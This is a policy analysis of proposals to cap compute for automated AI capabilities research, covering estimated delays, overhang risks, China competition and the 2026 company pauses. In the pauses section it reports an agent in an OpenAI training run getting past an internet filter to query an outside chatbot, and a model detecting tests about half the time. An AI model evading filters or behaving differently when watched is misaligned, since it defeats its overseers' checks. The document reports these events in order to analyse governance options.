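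Some cap designs would help a rival more than others. Moving chips from research to customers makes inference cheaper and gives competitors more outputs to distil, though only from models at the level the cap allows. Under the age rule, a Chinese company that bought access to a new model, perhaps through an intermediary, could use it for AI research during the nine months when the model's own developer could not. To prevent this, the developer would have to recognise and block such customers, which American companies have found hard to do with distillation.

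Without a cap, American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones. Before the rental rule, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese cloud companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity abroad by 2029. ChinaTalk gives 56 gigawatts as the expected American total at the end of 2026. A research cap would remove much of that advantage. If each American developer could use only 200,000 H100-equivalents for research, the 1.2 million that Chinese companies rent would equal the allowances of six developers, and Chinese companies would also have the chips in China itself.

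Controls on rented chips therefore make a domestic cap less risky, and the case for the cap is weaker if BIS doesn't enforce them. The controls may also make it harder to turn the cap into an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to be safe. But when BIS announced the rule, VOA reports, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures" to protect its interests.

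## How much time a cap could buy, and at what cost

A cap would slow automated research without ending it, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time. Dean and Larsen "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

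### Where a year could come from

Chip growth alone implies a delay of about this length. The company in Dean and Larsen's example uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the company would reach any given amount of research compute about 15 months later than it would without the cap. At OpenAI's growth rate of fourfold a year, the delay would be 13 months.

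The delay in capability would probably be a bit shorter than the 15-month lag, because the company would still have its models and methods from before the cap, and its human researchers would keep working. A year is therefore a reasonable guess if companies obey. If a company used 21% instead of 15%, which an audit with an error of 6 percentage points could miss, the lag would fall to under 12 months.

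A second approach models how AI speeds up AI research. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, modifies the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of suddenly cutting a company's research compute for experiments, agents and training to a tenth. In the modified model, takeoff, the climb from one capability milestone to a much higher one, takes about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

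The slowdown is less than tenfold for reasons that the model takes in steps.

1. The company keeps its best model but can add to its training only a tenth as fast, so progress at first falls tenfold.
2. Software keeps improving, which makes each new unit of training worth more. Progress recovers until capability grows as fast as software does.
3. Software itself now improves more slowly, because the company runs fewer experiments. It also has to get more of its progress from software than a company with plenty of chips would, so it uses up the easy ideas sooner.

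These steps lead to a formula for the slowdown:

slowdown = (n × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here n is the factor by which research effort falls, and β, as before, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort falls threefold and β is 1, takeoff is about 5.5 times slower. It would be three times slower if ideas never got harder to find, and ten times slower if they got harder extremely fast.

Simpler models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the quality of its current software, which works badly when compute is suddenly cut. Cutting the total tenfold overstates the slowdown, because it makes the company's existing AI worse overnight. Leaving the total alone understates the slowdown, because it lets new algorithms improve training runs that finished years ago. The post's own method treats all training as one continuous run, which probably understates the slowdown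 a little, because real companies sometimes have to start again from scratch.

If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, a 4.4-fold cut makes takeoff about 3.2 times slower. The delay then depends on how much of the takeoff is left when the cap begins.

| Time left at full speed | Time left under a 15% cap | Delay | Range of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months | 4 to 8 months |
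| 6 months | 19 months | 13 months | 7 to 17 months |
| 12 months | 38 months | 26 months | 15 to 34 months |

The table assumes that the number of chips stays fixed. If it grows, a share limit probably can't gain much more than the 15 months calculated above, so the last row is too high for Dean and Larsen's proposal. That row is more relevant to a cap set as a fixed amount of compute.

The model gives experiment compute nearly all the weight in research effort, and cutting AI labour matters less and less as automation proceeds. The estimate of a year's delay therefore applies to a limit on all research compute. On these assumptions, limiting only the number of agent copies would cause a much shorter delay. However, the weight on experiments comes from a poll of AI researchers, and the right weight depends on the disputed question of whether labour can replace experiments. The other main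 source of uncertainty is how fast software is improving now.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links progress to chips even more closely. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete. As a partial test, it compares models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rises with training compute in about the same way in both families, although their developers used different algorithms.

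If that held even at zero growth, a fixed limit on compute would eventually stop progress, while a share limit would only cause a one-time delay. In the AI Futures model, by contrast, software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. A test on two families of models can't settle this, because it doesn't show what a million automated researchers could do without new hardware.

### When to start, and what the year is for

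A cap that starts earlier can slow more of the rise in AI capabilities, but the delay may come while models aren't yet dangerous. Members of the AI Futures Project agree on strong limits once AI can fully automate coding, and their median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them think strong limits today would clearly do good on balance, while others think the effect would be neutral or slightly positive.

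The project's main worry about starting a cap early is that the United States could use up its lead over China before extra time matters most. But waiting is also risky, because the government may change its mind, or experts may not agree that AI has automated coding until it has passed a more dangerous milestone. The project's members all support a trial of a moderate cap now, so that companies and auditors learn how to run a strict one.

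A reader of the LessWrong post reported a similar pattern when he modelled military strikes on the AI supply chain. In his model, a strike that also removed 90% of the leading laboratory's compute delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it came early, but by only six months if it came near the end. The lengths of these delays aren't comparable with those from a cap, because a cap would destroy nothing, but in both cases acting later gives a shorter delay.

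How much an extra year helps depends on the field. Chan and colleagues note that in cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. Extra time helps more where the defence depends on factories and clinics. It also helps more if somebody has planned how to use it, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their measures in advance.

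Dean and Larsen would use the year to negotiate either Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China to control the pace of AI, or Plan S, MIRI's proposed international agreement. The AI Futures Project expects American limits alone to gain "at most a year or so" before China catches up, and an international agreement to gain years or even decades. A year is a short time to negotiate such an agreement, especially since some of the technology for verifying it could take several years to build.

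### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own research in 2026, and these are the closest real cases to a cap.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Work on other models |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments | Lower-risk training |
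| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Probably over, at least in part, by November | Work on less capable models |

The details of the August pause come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the details about Anthropic come from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Rodriguez describes OpenAI's decision as expensive and admirable, but she adds that outside testers later found that Astra could detect that it was being tested about half the time. She says OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

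The September pause is the most relevant to an inference cap, because research agents are models that use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the other work. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

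Some of the paused work had probably resumed by November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, since it's hard to finish and test a new model without running it. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher used about four times as much agent work per day, measured by price, as in mid-August. Either the pause was brief or researchers did most of their work with models it didn't cover.

These cases show that a developer can switch off internal inference quickly when it wants to. They are much weaker evidence about whether a cap could last. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and each was fixing a security problem, so the pause could end once the problem was fixed. Work could also move elsewhere inside the company, as it did at OpenAI in August. A cap meant to last a year would have to hold while nothing had visibly gone wrong, with rivals watching for any company that restarted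 early.

### Cures that arrive later

Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and new technologies forward by years or decades. Delaying it by a year would delay those benefits too, and the cures would come too late for patients who died during that year.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what the world would lose under a cap. In September 2026, *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much welfare or capability would be lost per unit of time if frontier training stopped or slowed heavily. The person asking hadn't seen a great analysis. In the question's scenario, people can still fine-tune existing models, build better tools around them and reorganise companies to use them. This is the right comparison because a cap on research would still allow all of these activities.

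Rodriguez argues that today's models could already transform science and medicine, and that people have barely begun to use them. Reallocating compute would give customers more inference, so a hospital or drug company could do more with this year's model while it waited for the next. The argument is stronger for tasks that current models can do but few people can afford than for discoveries that need a better model.

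As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years. A year's delay loses about 2% of them. If a catastrophe would destroy all of them, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. The AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, in which regulation lowers the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%, would easily justify the delay. A total risk of 1% would not, because the delay could remove at most one percentage point. This calculation leaves out everything else a catastrophe would destroy, which favors the delay, and the people who would die waiting, which counts against it.

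### Safety research with weaker models

Critics can also say that a cap deprives safety researchers of their best AI assistants. If researchers need a nearly superhuman assistant to learn how to control superhuman AI, an extra year with today's models may not help them much.

But a cap can also increase the amount of safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a 20% cap raises other research, which includes safety, from 4% to 11% of a company's compute. The slowdown formula implies that this cap would make takeoff about 2.5 times as long. If safety research got all of the increase, it would have about seven times as much compute before the company reached any given milestone. That is a large gain even if safety work depends only partly on compute. The gain would disappear if auditors counted most useful safety projects as capabilities research.

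A rule about which models may do research conflicts more directly with safety research. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, safety researchers might have to study a new model with the help of an old one. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Another option it gives is to allow new models only in safety research that the company publishes.

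### When the cap ends

While a cap is in force, chips and untested ideas accumulate. If the cap then ends, the company can use both at once, and progress could be faster than if there had been no cap.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what happens after a pause. If progress resumes at its old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by a year. If companies catch up with an underlying curve once they are free to, most of the delay disappears. The truth probably lies between the two, and where it lies also determines whether a leading company that pauses loses its lead. One way to find out would be to estimate how much worse GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. If it would have been much worse, algorithms matter more than accumulated chips.

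Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the strongest case that accumulated chips are dangerous. Plan A would pause software progress around 2030 while the stock of compute kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and if it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take a day.

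A one-year cap would let much less compute build up, but the effect would still be serious. Suppose an explosion would take 12 months without a cap. The cap delays its start by a year, and the company's fleet grows 3.3-fold in that time. By the same estimate, the larger fleet makes the explosion about 2.3 times faster once the cap ends, so it takes just over five months. It finishes only about five months later than it would have without the cap, and governments have less than half as long to react while it is happening.

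This example is pessimistic about the cap because it assumes that the cap ends exactly when the explosion starts. A cap that stayed in place would slow the explosion itself. Regulators could also raise the limit gradually instead of removing it. But they would have to do this just when companies most wanted the chips back, and a company can move chips from customers to research within days.

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, draws a similar conclusion about pauses, which don't give people the most time in the critical range of capabilities. He would use several layers of limits on research compute, adjusted as conditions change, along with a tax on deployment that depends on a model's capability.

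Unused algorithms could also speed up AI progress if a deal broke down. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones immediately. Compute reallocation is safer in this respect because it bans no algorithms, though researchers would still have a backlog of ideas they hadn't been able to test at full scale.

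Plan A relies on a threat to prevent an intelligence explosion: each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a violation could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. And if the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The fear of retaliation that stops each side from striking first in a nuclear standoff would here stop a country from punishing a violation.

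Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let capability rise slowly through software. Little extra compute would then build up that could drive a sudden jump in capability. Governments could add hardware later if they decided that was safer, whereas destroying existing hardware would be very hard. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models with readable reasoning may be safer than small ones without it. A ban on new chips would also remove the customer sales that make reallocating compute bearable for companies.

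How much this matters depends on how great the danger would be without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if compute bottlenecks would otherwise have prevented an explosion, a large stockpile of chips could cause one. The same applies on a smaller scale to a short cap, so people who think the danger today is modest have the most reason to fear a rebound.

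### A government with a favourite company

Chan and colleagues warn that a government that can slow AI research can also exempt a company it favours. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if the government regulates badly.

A compute share leaves less room for favoritism than a risk ceiling, but doesn't eliminate it. An official could audit one company every week and another once a year, or accept one company's claim that its agents were doing safety research and reject a rival's. A company could also bribe the government to ignore violations, though the AI Futures Project thinks people would catch this more easily when the rule is a simple number. Published breakdowns from several independent auditors would also help, because companies could see when they were being treated worse than their rivals.

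Limiting government power could still leave power concentrated in a company. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those the public can use, which would give that company economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. A cap could keep this gap smaller. But an exempt company would have almost no rivals with the same advantage, so selective enforcement could be worse than no cap.

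### Waiting for a threshold

IFP would prepare for a slowdown now but start one only if automated research passed a threshold of severe risk. Until then, it wants measures that do little harm if the risk turns out to be low, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't leave behind a regulator that others could misuse. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would write guidelines and have a budget of at least $84 million a year.

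The guidelines would set out which risks are unacceptable, what human oversight automated research needs, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. They would also cover how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP thinks the guidelines would be useful mainly because they would make government and industry think through what to do after an explosion of capabilities. It doesn't expect anyone to follow them exactly.

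This avoids a year of lost benefits if no explosion comes, but the cap might start too late. In the earlier table, a strict cap that begins with 12 months of full-speed progress left can buy far more time than one that begins with three. A threshold based on measured speed could also trigger late because companies' data arrive with a delay. When IFP wrote in August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up, but METR has since found one at Anthropic. That makes choosing the threshold more urgent, though it doesn't prove severe risk.

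Chan and colleagues offer a broader set of tools. Companies might have to monitor their automated research closely or consult more people before continuing it. Some systems might have to run on networks cut off from the internet. Governments could also steer research towards safety and neglected diseases with tax breaks, prizes, grants of compute or promises to buy the results. Unlike a cap on compute, isolation and monitoring could make each month of research less dangerous, though they wouldn't necessarily slow it much.

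| Proposal | When it would start | What it would restrict | Time it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen | January 2027 | Share of compute for capabilities research | About a year |
| IFP | When research passes a risk threshold | The riskiest automated research | Depends on how early the threshold triggers |
| Chan and colleagues | As evidence of benefits and risks emerges | Capability growth, particular workloads, unsafe deployment | Depends on the limits chosen |

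Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* in March 2026. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he argued that a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. Coordination would answer the objection that defeats a single company's pause, which is that its competitors would pull ahead.

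Many supporters of pacing seem to want something milder than Dean and Larsen do. Dean Ball, who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. If automation had already made research ten times faster, a cap that made progress 3.2 times slower would fit that description, leaving progress at about three times today's pace. The same cap imposed in January 2027, before any such acceleration, would initially push progress well below today's pace, and many signatories might not support it.
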